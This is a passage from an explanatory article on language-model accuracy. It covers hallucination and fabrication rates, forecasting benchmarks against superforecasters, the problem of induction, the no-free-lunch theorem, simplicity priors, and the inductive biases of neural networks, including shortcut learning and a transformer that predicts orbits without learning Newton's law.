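The paper's title refers to the relative increase in the error rate, which was greater for larger models. But the relative increase is also greater when the starting error rate is lower, even if the number of extra errors is the same. In percentage points, the increase was no greater at 32 billion parameters than at 4 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model, the largest, was more accurate throughout, and by the end of a biography about 43% of its claims were false, compared with about 81% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

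Other measurements support the idea that one false claim makes the next more likely. In the smallest Qwen model, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. From the smallest model to the 8-billion-parameter one, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. These figures imply that the chance after a false claim fell less, from about 80% to about 50%.

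Chakrabarti then tried to interrupt the process. The experiment compared the probability a model gave to each possible next piece of text with the probability a larger model gave it. For each candidate x, the gap between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is the larger model's. The average of δ² equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap. Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average gap fixed, and false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% in six models.

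This suggests that some errors come from how a model selects words, as well as from missing knowledge. It doesn't show that the models could have avoided those errors on their own, because the adjustment used information from the larger model at each step. Chakrabarti used a Claude model with web search to judge which claims were false, and did not check its results against human judgements.

### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

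A forecast is a useful test of accuracy because the answer can't be in the training data. If a model has learned a popular misconception about how elections or markets work and makes a bad prediction because of it, its score will be worse once the result is known.

Forecasting tests also give no advantage to confident guessing. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a version of the Brier score that counts the squared gap between forecast and outcome once per question, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are half those on the scale used earlier. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 50% always scores 0.25. One who says 100% scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which gives a worse average of 0.5.

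ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. It adjusts scores for question difficulty because people and AI systems answered different questions.

Superforecasters had a clear lead over language models in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), scoring 0.081 (lower is better), ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. The institute's later analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. It based that rate on the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20,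 which scored 0.102 a year later. The analysis projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result in line with this in July 2026. Several systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, and the highest-ranked of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. The data could not show a difference between the systems and the superforecasters, but this does not establish that they are equal. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a company blog post from the same month, reported that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, with a score of 69.3 on a scale where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

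The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgement. New AI systems are tested every two weeks, so one could also beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in these objections, but the differences in test conditions are real.

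The weighting of the questions also adds some uncertainty. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 database questions. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a database question, and the result depends heavily on a small set of questions.

A forecasting contest between people and AI systems produced a similar result. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth places, while people took third and fourth.

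Before that win, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) warned against treating such tournaments as strict tests of AI against people. Its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thought they were close.

These forecasting systems can search the news, consult databases and combine several models, rather than rely only on a language model's memory. One read election results in Amharic from official documents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. It also reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would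 affect the chance of a stock market crash. Systems that score well on ordinary forecasts may therefore do less well on the questions that matter most when people choose a policy.

### Size, capability, release date and abstention

Newer models are often larger and more capable, so it is hard to tell which of these differences improves accuracy. In the code study, all four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer dated from 2023 or 2024, while all five with at least 80 billion dated from 2025 or 2026. The difference in accuracy between the two groups could come from size, better training methods or both.

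Comparing models of similar size helps separate these explanations. Five models in that study had 30 to 32 billion parameters, but their overall fabrication rates ranged from 29% to 68%. The best of the five was released in 2026 and the worst in 2025, but a 2024 model did better than one from 2026, so neither size nor release date explains the ordering.

The reverse comparison holds the training recipe nearly constant and changes the model's size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both fabricated on 46% of requests. The larger one fabricated slightly less often on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible things that don't exist (80% against 79%). This is only one pair, and the difference in size is smaller in practice than the names suggest, because each model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, 3.6 billion in the smaller one and 5.1 billion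 in the larger.

Few of these relations have a published correlation coefficient. The code study reports Spearman correlations, which compare the ranking of models by size with their ranking by fabrication rate. A value of −1 would mean that each model fabricated less than every smaller one.

| Relation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Size and fabrication on impossible requests | −0.71 across 17 models (Dasu and colleagues) |
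| Size and fabrication on plausible things that don't exist | −0.47 across 17 models (Dasu and colleagues) |
| Size and accuracy | Clear positive trend in a chart (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Size and hallucination rate | No consistent trend in the reported results (Jackson and colleagues) |
| General capability and net score | No reliable relation in a chart (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Factuality and honesty in Dutch | Weak positive trend in a chart (Samson and colleagues) |
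| Release date and forecasting accuracy | Improvement over time, extrapolated from a trend (Forecasting Research Institute) |

The correlation of −0.71 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation of −0.47 is less certain, because one at least that strong would appear about 6% of the time if size had no effect. Neither correlation separates the effect of size from that of release date.

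Google's models show most clearly that a model's tendency to abstain can change separately from its knowledge. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had the same 88% hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11%, and its estimated accuracy was 59%, compared with 53% for Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier and easier set of questions. A later release date can't explain the drop by itself, because Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69% on the same leaderboard.

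## Why learning from data requires an inductive bias

More capable models did better on most of the tests described so far, but even a very capable learner cannot work out new cases from its data alone. Like the numbers 2, 4, 8, any set of examples fits several rules that disagree about new cases. To choose between those rules, a learner needs something besides the examples, whether it is a person, a language model or an ideal machine with unlimited computing power.

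### The problem of induction

The philosopher David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has, and Hume asked what justifies the step from past to future. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) divides his argument into two parts. Logic can't justify the step, because supposing that bread will stop nourishing people involves no contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past since it always has is already assuming that the past is a guide to the future.

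Even someone who trusts past patterns has to choose which pattern to continue, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1954. Suppose we call an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two patterns fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and the other predicts that they will be blue.

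Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, made a similar argument about computer programs. Suppose a program considers every possible rule for answering yes-or-no questions and keeps all the rules that fit its examples, without preferring any of them. On any new case, exactly half of the remaining rules give "yes", because for each rule there is another that differs only on that case. The program can repeat the answers in its examples but can't answer anything else. To go further, it needs some reason besides fit with the examples to prefer one rule to another. Mitchell called any such reason a bias, without implying a fault.

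### A rule over three features

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the problem with oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, and a learner must predict whether it will be tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl, and a rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner has tried five of the eight kinds, the labels of the other three are unknown, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit the data.

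Whatever the learner predicts for the three untried kinds, one of the eight rules agrees with all three predictions and another disagrees with all three. The table covers all eight.

| Correct predictions out of three | Number of rules under which this happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 8 = 1.5 correct predictions out of three, or half. This average is the same whether the learner expects earlier patterns to continue, expects them to reverse or tosses a coin. A supercomputer could list the eight rules faster than a person, but the averages would still be equal.

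More examples leave fewer cases to predict, but they give no reason to prefer either answer for those that remain. With 20 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are 1,048,576 kinds of bowl. A learner that had tried a million of them would still have 48,576 to predict, and for each one, half the rules that fit the examples would predict yes and half would predict no.

A bias can break the tie. Suppose the learner assumes that taste depends on at most one feature. Only eight of the 256 rules fit this assumption: always tasty, never tasty, and two rules for each feature, such as "tasty if hot" and "tasty if cold". Three well-chosen bowls are then enough to identify the right one. For example, if a cold, dull, odourless bowl is bad, a cold, bright, smelly one is bad, and a hot, dull, smelly one is good, only "tasty if hot" fits. The learner can then predict all five untried kinds, and its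 predictions will be correct if taste does depend on at most one feature.

Now suppose that oatmeal is tasty only when it is both hot and bright. All three bowls are then bad, and the same learner concludes that oatmeal is never tasty, which is wrong for two of the five untried kinds. The learner has no sign that its eight rules are too limited until it tries a hot, bright bowl, when none of them will fit all the bowls it has tried. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that a program can't learn a concept it has no way to describe, and proposed a framework for extending the program's language automatically.

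### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this tie, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In its simplest form, there is a finite set of possible inputs, and a labelling f gives each input its true label, yes or no. A learning algorithm A is any procedure that takes a sample of labelled inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. Let L(A, f) be the share of unseen inputs that A labels wrongly. If every labelling f is equally likely, and the sample leaves out at least one input, then for every algorithm A

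E[L(A, f)] = 1/2

where E is the average over all labellings.

The result assumes that only errors on unseen inputs count and that every wrong label counts equally. Wolpert also showed that with squared error, which forecasting tournaments use, some algorithms do better than others even when all labellings are equally likely. For example, if the labels are random, no one can predict them better than chance, but always saying 50% gets a better average score than guessing with full confidence.

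The theorem applies even to testing ideas on new data. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data and chooses whichever of several methods predicts that part best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second researcher who chooses the method that predicts it worst. If each possible labelling counts equally, the two researchers do equally well on average. Wolpert concedes that it's hard to construct a case in which the second researcher wins, and that hardly any scientist would follow that approach. He argues that preferring the first approach rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down precisely.

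An algorithm's expected accuracy is a sum over all labellings:

expected accuracy = Σ P(f) × a(f)

where P(f) is the probability that the world presents labelling f, and a(f) is the algorithm's accuracy on unseen inputs when f is true. The algorithm determines a(f), and the world determines P(f). Under the theorem, the plain sum of a(f) is the same for every algorithm, so an algorithm that does better on some labellings must do worse on others. It comes out ahead only if the labellings on which it does well are the more probable ones.

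### Objections to the equal-likelihood assumption

If every labelling is equally likely, the labels are like the results of separate coin tosses, and seeing some of them tells you nothing about the rest. Critics have therefore objected that the theorem describes a universe in which learning is impossible by definition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and add that Wolpert has given no good reason to treat all labellings as equally likely. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't need this assumption: any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where a different algorithm does well.

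Wolpert replies that he uses equal likelihood as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that it describes the world. He also argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another must say which kind of order they expect the world to have. Saying only that the world is more orderly than coin tosses isn't enough, because different kinds of order favour different algorithms.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think people can meet this demand without a single grand assumption about the universe. Particular inferences depend on local assumptions, such as that future patients will resemble those in a medical trial. Many standard algorithms likewise take two inputs, the data and a model that states the user's assumptions. Mathematicians can then prove that an algorithm does well if the model is right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that each local assumption needs its own support, which may come from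 another inference with further assumptions, and so on without end. They disagree with Wolpert about how to justify a bias, but they agree with him that an algorithm working from data alone must have one.

### Why a preference for simplicity works so often

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data have a kind of order that many learners can exploit. They measure it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can print the results of a million coin tosses. Among all strings of the same length, at most one in 512 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string. So if all datasets were equally likely, a learner would almost never get one that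 could be compressed by much.

To find out whether real labels are like this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress them. If two people have the same network, one can send the other a label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives to that label. With ten equally common categories, a label takes about 3.3 bits without the network, but 0.15 bits if the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.9. Even after adding the bits needed to describe the network itself, the total was well below the labels' original size for two image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tested. This would be extraordinarily unlikely if the labels were random.

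They conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple rules can do well in many fields, and that neural networks have such a preference. Even networks designed for images did well on tables of data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays.

This is good evidence about the world, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Wolpert says that a similar argument assumes a particular prior (the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data) and then shows that some algorithms do better under it. The evidence comes from past datasets, so applying it to future ones relies on induction. People may also be more likely to collect and share datasets in which they expect to find a pattern.

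A simple rule can also be false. If a thermometer reads too high or too low at random, the errors make its record harder to compress. If it always reads two degrees too high, its record is almost as compressible as a correct one. This is a coherent error, a mistake that follows a consistent rule. A learner that prefers simple rules can smooth out the random errors, but it will learn the coherent one as part of the pattern.

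### How complexity limits error

Goldblum and colleagues use a mathematical bound to explain why simple rules are safer. Suppose a learner chooses a rule h after seeing n examples. Let R̂(h) be the share of those examples that the rule gets wrong, and R(h) the share it would get wrong among all cases of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K log 2 + log 1/δ) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, and log is the natural logarithm.

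The formula comes from two steps. First, for a single rule fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on the examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A learner that searches through many rules might find one that fits by luck, so the second step divides the total permitted chance of failure δ among them. A rule whose program is K bits long gets a share of δ × 2^(−K), so longer rules get much smaller shares. The shares add up to no more than δ if no program is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

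The table shows the result for 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, which means the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%.

| Length of the rule | Largest gap between error on the examples and true error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.06 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.59 |

If a 1,000-bit rule is wrong on 2% of the examples, its true error is at most about 8%. For a 100,000-bit rule with the same record, the limit is 61%. That limit is useless for a yes-or-no question, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The longer rule may still be very accurate, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. It would take about 10 million examples to bring the limit within 6 percentage points of the longer rule's error on the examples.

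K can be small even for a network with many parameters, because a very large network can represent a rule with a short description. Goldblum and colleagues point out that such bounds can be informative even for models with many more parameters than examples. They use similar reasoning to show that researchers can safely choose among many models. If researchers pick the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with a probability above 99%.

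The bound holds whatever the true labels are, but it is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it limits only the gap between a rule's error on the sample and its error on future cases. If labels came from coin tosses, a short rule would almost always be wrong on about half of a large sample, and it would be wrong on about half of future cases. Very rarely, a short rule would fit the random labels well by luck. Such samples fall within the 5% of cases in which the bound may fail, but a learner could not tell that it had received one.

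Wolpert objects that many guarantees of this kind describe how often a method fails across all the samples a learner might have received, while the learner needs to know what to expect given the sample it has. To conclude that a good fit isn't luck, the learner must already assume that simple rules are reasonably likely to be true.

The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases. It measures error against the labels, which may be wrong. If a medical database consistently lists the wrong dose for a type of drug, a short rule that reproduces the database perfectly has zero error by this measure.

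### When evidence overcomes a prior

Two learners with different priors can still reach the same conclusion if they see enough evidence. Under Bayes's rule, each observation multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The table shows what happens when each observation favours the truth by 2 to 1.

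| Prior odds against the truth | Observations needed to reach even odds | Probability of the truth after 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 99.9999% |
| 1 million to 1 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion to 1 | 30 | 52% |
| Prior probability of zero | Never | 0% |

Twenty observations that each double the odds overcome odds of a million to one against, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A prior of zero stays at zero, whatever the likelihood ratio. The calculation assumes the observations are independent. Twenty newspapers that copy the same report provide little more evidence than one.

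In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about the merging of opinions. Suppose two people see the same observations and update by Bayes's rule. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their predictions about all future observations will become arbitrarily close.

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it also covers patterns in an endless series of observations. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives some probability to every finite run of heads and tails, but zero probability to a series in which 60% of the tosses are heads in the long run, so no number of tosses will change their mind. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and two people who agree may still be wrong, since they may both have ruled out the truth. A learner must not have ruled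 out anything that can really happen if its predictions are to approach the true probabilities.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that meets this condition very broadly. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program can produce, and more to patterns with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a learner using this prior to predict such a pattern one binary digit at a time makes at most about K wrong predictions, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the pattern.

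The learner always predicts the digit backed by more total weight, so each error eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is at least 2^(−K), so the total can't halve more than K times. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 errors, even over a billion predictions.

This is the strongest argument for the optimistic view that a powerful enough reasoner will find the truth from almost any starting point. However, no real machine can carry out the full procedure, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The limit also doesn't determine when the errors will happen. A learner making only 500 predictions about a 1,000-bit pattern would not be guaranteed to get any of them right.

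### Hypotheses that evidence cannot separate

An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If no possible observation is, then no amount of data can change the prior odds. For example, Brahe's notebook would contain the same numbers if Mars had always been slightly lower in the sky and his instrument had read too high by exactly that amount. An astronomer could detect the error by checking the instrument against another one, but a learner with access only to the notebook could not, however intelligent it was.

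Wolpert applies the same idea to science as a whole. Two universes might produce identical results in every experiment done so far but differ in the next one. Scientists could not tell from the existing data which universe they were in.

A preference for simplicity can settle such cases, but which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. In English, "green" is a basic word and "grue" needs a complicated definition. The reverse would be true in a language with basic words for "grue" and its opposite. A learner that preferred short descriptions in that language would expect the first emerald examined in 2030 to be blue.

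A prior based on program length depends on the programming language. Suppose that each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, and that in one language rule A takes 200 bits and rule B takes 1,000. A then starts out 2⁸⁰⁰ times as probable as B. In another language, with a built-in command for rule B, A might take 250 bits and B only 10, which makes B 2²⁴⁰ times as probable as A. If A is true and each observation is twice as probable under A as under B, a learner using the second language needs 240 observations before it finds A as likely as B.

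This effect is limited because a program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length, and changing the language can lengthen a description by no more than that. The choice of language can therefore decide the outcome when data are limited, but it matters less as data accumulate, provided that the data can distinguish between the rules.

Researchers have looked for a programming language that would be the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank languages by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only languages with short translations to and from a reference language, but someone still has to choose the reference language.

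### How a bad prior can ruin an ideal agent

Prior beliefs can do more damage when a learner's actions determine what it observes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a program can describe, updates by Bayes's rule and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gives each of these environments a nonzero prior, but that may not be enough to ensure that it eventually corrects its mistakes.

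Leike and Hutter proved that an agent may never correct a bad prior. For any computable policy, such as always turning left, they constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives it reward again once it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations are the same as they would be in an environment without this penalty, so it never finds evidence against the prior.

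If rewards lie on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any small positive number ε, the prior can make the agent believe with probability 1/(1 + ε) that deviating from the policy will end all reward. The most it can expect from deviating is then ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating will end all reward, and it will stick with any policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward.

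In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only a third of them right. AIXI follows the policy and does worse than random guessing, which would get half right. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but never learns what other actions would have brought. If the agent cares only about its next reward, the problem does not arise in this task, because a threat of future loss has no effect.

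Other priors cause different failures. With an "indifference" prior, an agent with a finite lifetime considers all actions equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel" prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI, from acting at all. These results show that unlimited computing power and correct updating don't guarantee success under every prior, even when the prior rules out no computable environment. They don't show that real systems are likely to fail in these ways, because the languages behind such priors are highly artificial. Leike and Hutter call those behind the dogmatic and indifference priors unnatural.

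The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by trying actions that its current beliefs don't recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random with its current probability and acts for a time as if it were true. A dogmatic agent would then occasionally deviate and discover that the threat was false. But some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter warn that one such method requires the agent to take actions that it knows are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

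### Computing power and the choice of bias

Every learner that goes beyond its examples has a bias, but a bias does not have to cause errors. When taste did depend on only one feature, the learner that assumed so was right about every bowl after only three examples. An unbiased learner would have had to try all eight kinds of bowl.

More computing power can help a learner make better use of its bias. The learner can consider more rules, work out more of their consequences and find cases where the rules give different predictions. It can also try several biases and keep the one that best predicts data held back from training, which is how developers often choose between models. This works well when the held-back data resemble the cases that matter and have correct labels, but computation alone can't establish either condition.

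The same is true of neural networks. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that pure reasoning can't justify expecting a rule that fits its training examples to do well on other examples. Anyone who trains a network and uses it on new cases is therefore assuming something about the physical world.

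## What neural networks are biased towards

A neural network's assumptions about the world come from how developers build and train it, not from a list they give it. Most common designs favour simple functions, which is a large part of why they learn so well, but a simple function can also fit the training data for the wrong reason.

### Where a network's bias comes from

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to each total. One common activation, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit the data. A great many different sets of weights would fit the same data.

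Four design choices influence which setting of the weights training reaches. The architecture, the arrangement of layers and activations, makes some functions easier to express than others. The encoding of the inputs determines which inputs start out alike. For example, a network that receives temperatures as numbers starts with 20 close to 21, while one that receives each temperature as a separate symbol has to learn that they are close. The training objective defines what counts as an error. The optimiser changes the weights, usually in small steps that each reduce the error a little.

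Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on new data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, use this result to cast doubt on many researchers' view that the optimiser steers networks towards functions that work on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, likewise report that choosing weights at random in this way produces roughly the same functions as ordinary training, with roughly the same probabilities. They suspect that the optimiser matters more in large systems such as GPT-4.

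### Evidence for a preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i starts at 0. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula for it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

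GPT-3 could have learned this preference for simple sequences from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. Each model generated a ten-symbol sequence using two different symbols. A sequence that repeats one symbol had a complexity of 1, and one that alternates between the two had a complexity of 2. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 1, but the untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. Trained GPT-2 models showed an even stronger preference for simple sequences.

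Choosing a neural network's weights at random can favour simple functions, because a very large share of the possible settings produce them. Complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which are unlikely to arise by chance.

Mingard and colleagues measured this in networks small enough to study in detail. The networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 combinations, and gave a yes-or-no answer to each. That makes 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network expressed each time. They estimated the complexity K of a function f by how well a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. When the bias was strong, the probability of a function was roughly

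P(f) ∝ 2^(−K)

so each extra bit of complexity halved it. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and the two effects cancel out. The network was therefore about as likely to express one of the few functions at a low level of complexity as one of the vast number at a high level.

If the bias were slightly weaker, so that each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 100 would then be 1,024 times as probable in total as functions of complexity 50.

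In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reported the exponential pattern in ReLU networks, but they couldn't easily weaken the bias to test whether it was why the networks worked. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using the S-shaped activation function tanh and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64.

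On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. A learner with no bias did no better than chance, because about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half of the data perfectly. The researchers found a similar pattern in larger networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the true one, so their errors tended to come from leaving something out.

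### Which networks prefer simplicity

Some neural networks lack this bias towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues measured the functions that networks of many designs compute with random weights, and found that ReLU activations strongly biased them towards simple functions. So did residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal values together biased the networks towards complex functions. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, combines parts that have each effect, and is biased overall towards simple sequences.

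The number of units in each layer had no effect on the complexity of the functions the networks favoured. A bigger network of the same design can therefore learn more functions and still have the same bias. The stronger preference in the largest GPT-3 models probably came from training.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and quickly varying patterns. With random weights, its output looked like white noise, and the network was practically useless for learning.

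In another experiment, the researchers chose a task where the usual bias is harmful. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network had to determine whether the remainder after dividing their sum by M was in the lower half of the possible remainders. A ReLU network learned the rule when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, the answer switched more often as the sum increased, and the network could fit every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned them to favour higher complexity.

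The rule for M = 4 is as easy to program as the rule for M = 10, so simplicity for a ReLU network has more to do with how smoothly the output changes with the input than with the length of the program. This is a practical case of the problem with "green" and "grue", where which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. Goldblum and colleagues add that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input. Some short algorithms need many repeated steps, so a transformer can't carry them out directly and may learn a substitute that works only on cases like those in training.

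### How a preference for simplicity produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a simple cue that works in training and replaces the rule the developers intended. Teney and colleagues created one by adding a band of colour to images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the correct answer rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity, so a network could do well by using either. They then tested the networks on images where only the digit predicted the answer, and on others where only the colour did.

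Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Networks tuned towards medium complexity learned the digits best, and accuracy on digits fell again at higher levels. The training images did not show that the digit mattered rather than the colour, so the networks' bias determined which cue they used.

Testing on held-back data doesn't expose a shortcut if the cue also works on that data. The complexity bound doesn't expose it either, because a network that relies on colour is simple, and it stays accurate until the colours change.

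*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that simple solutions are usually preferable, but argues that a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial one. The paper proposes checking for shortcuts by training a deliberately limited network on the same data. If this network solves a task that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut. Developers still have to work out which examples would separate the shortcut from the intended rule.

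### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where, unlike in the digit experiment, the researchers planted no wrong cue. The correct explanation in this case is well known. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. The force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The paper tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn this law.

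They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. On systems it had not seen in training, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

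The researchers tested what the model had learned by giving it new tasks, since the way a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. They made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended on physical quantities, such as a planet's relative position and velocity, and fine-tuned (trained a little further) a separate copy of the model on each. A model that relied on those quantities would give similar answers for two orbits when the quantities were similar. But the fine-tuned models often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and different answers for very similar ones.

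Next, they fine-tuned the model to output forces. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, its predictions were poor. They then repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a model can't work out the force from positions alone. They therefore included two known forces from each test system, so that the model only had to work out the effect of distance. Finally, they took the model's answers on five different samples and used a program to search for formulas that best fit them.

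| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

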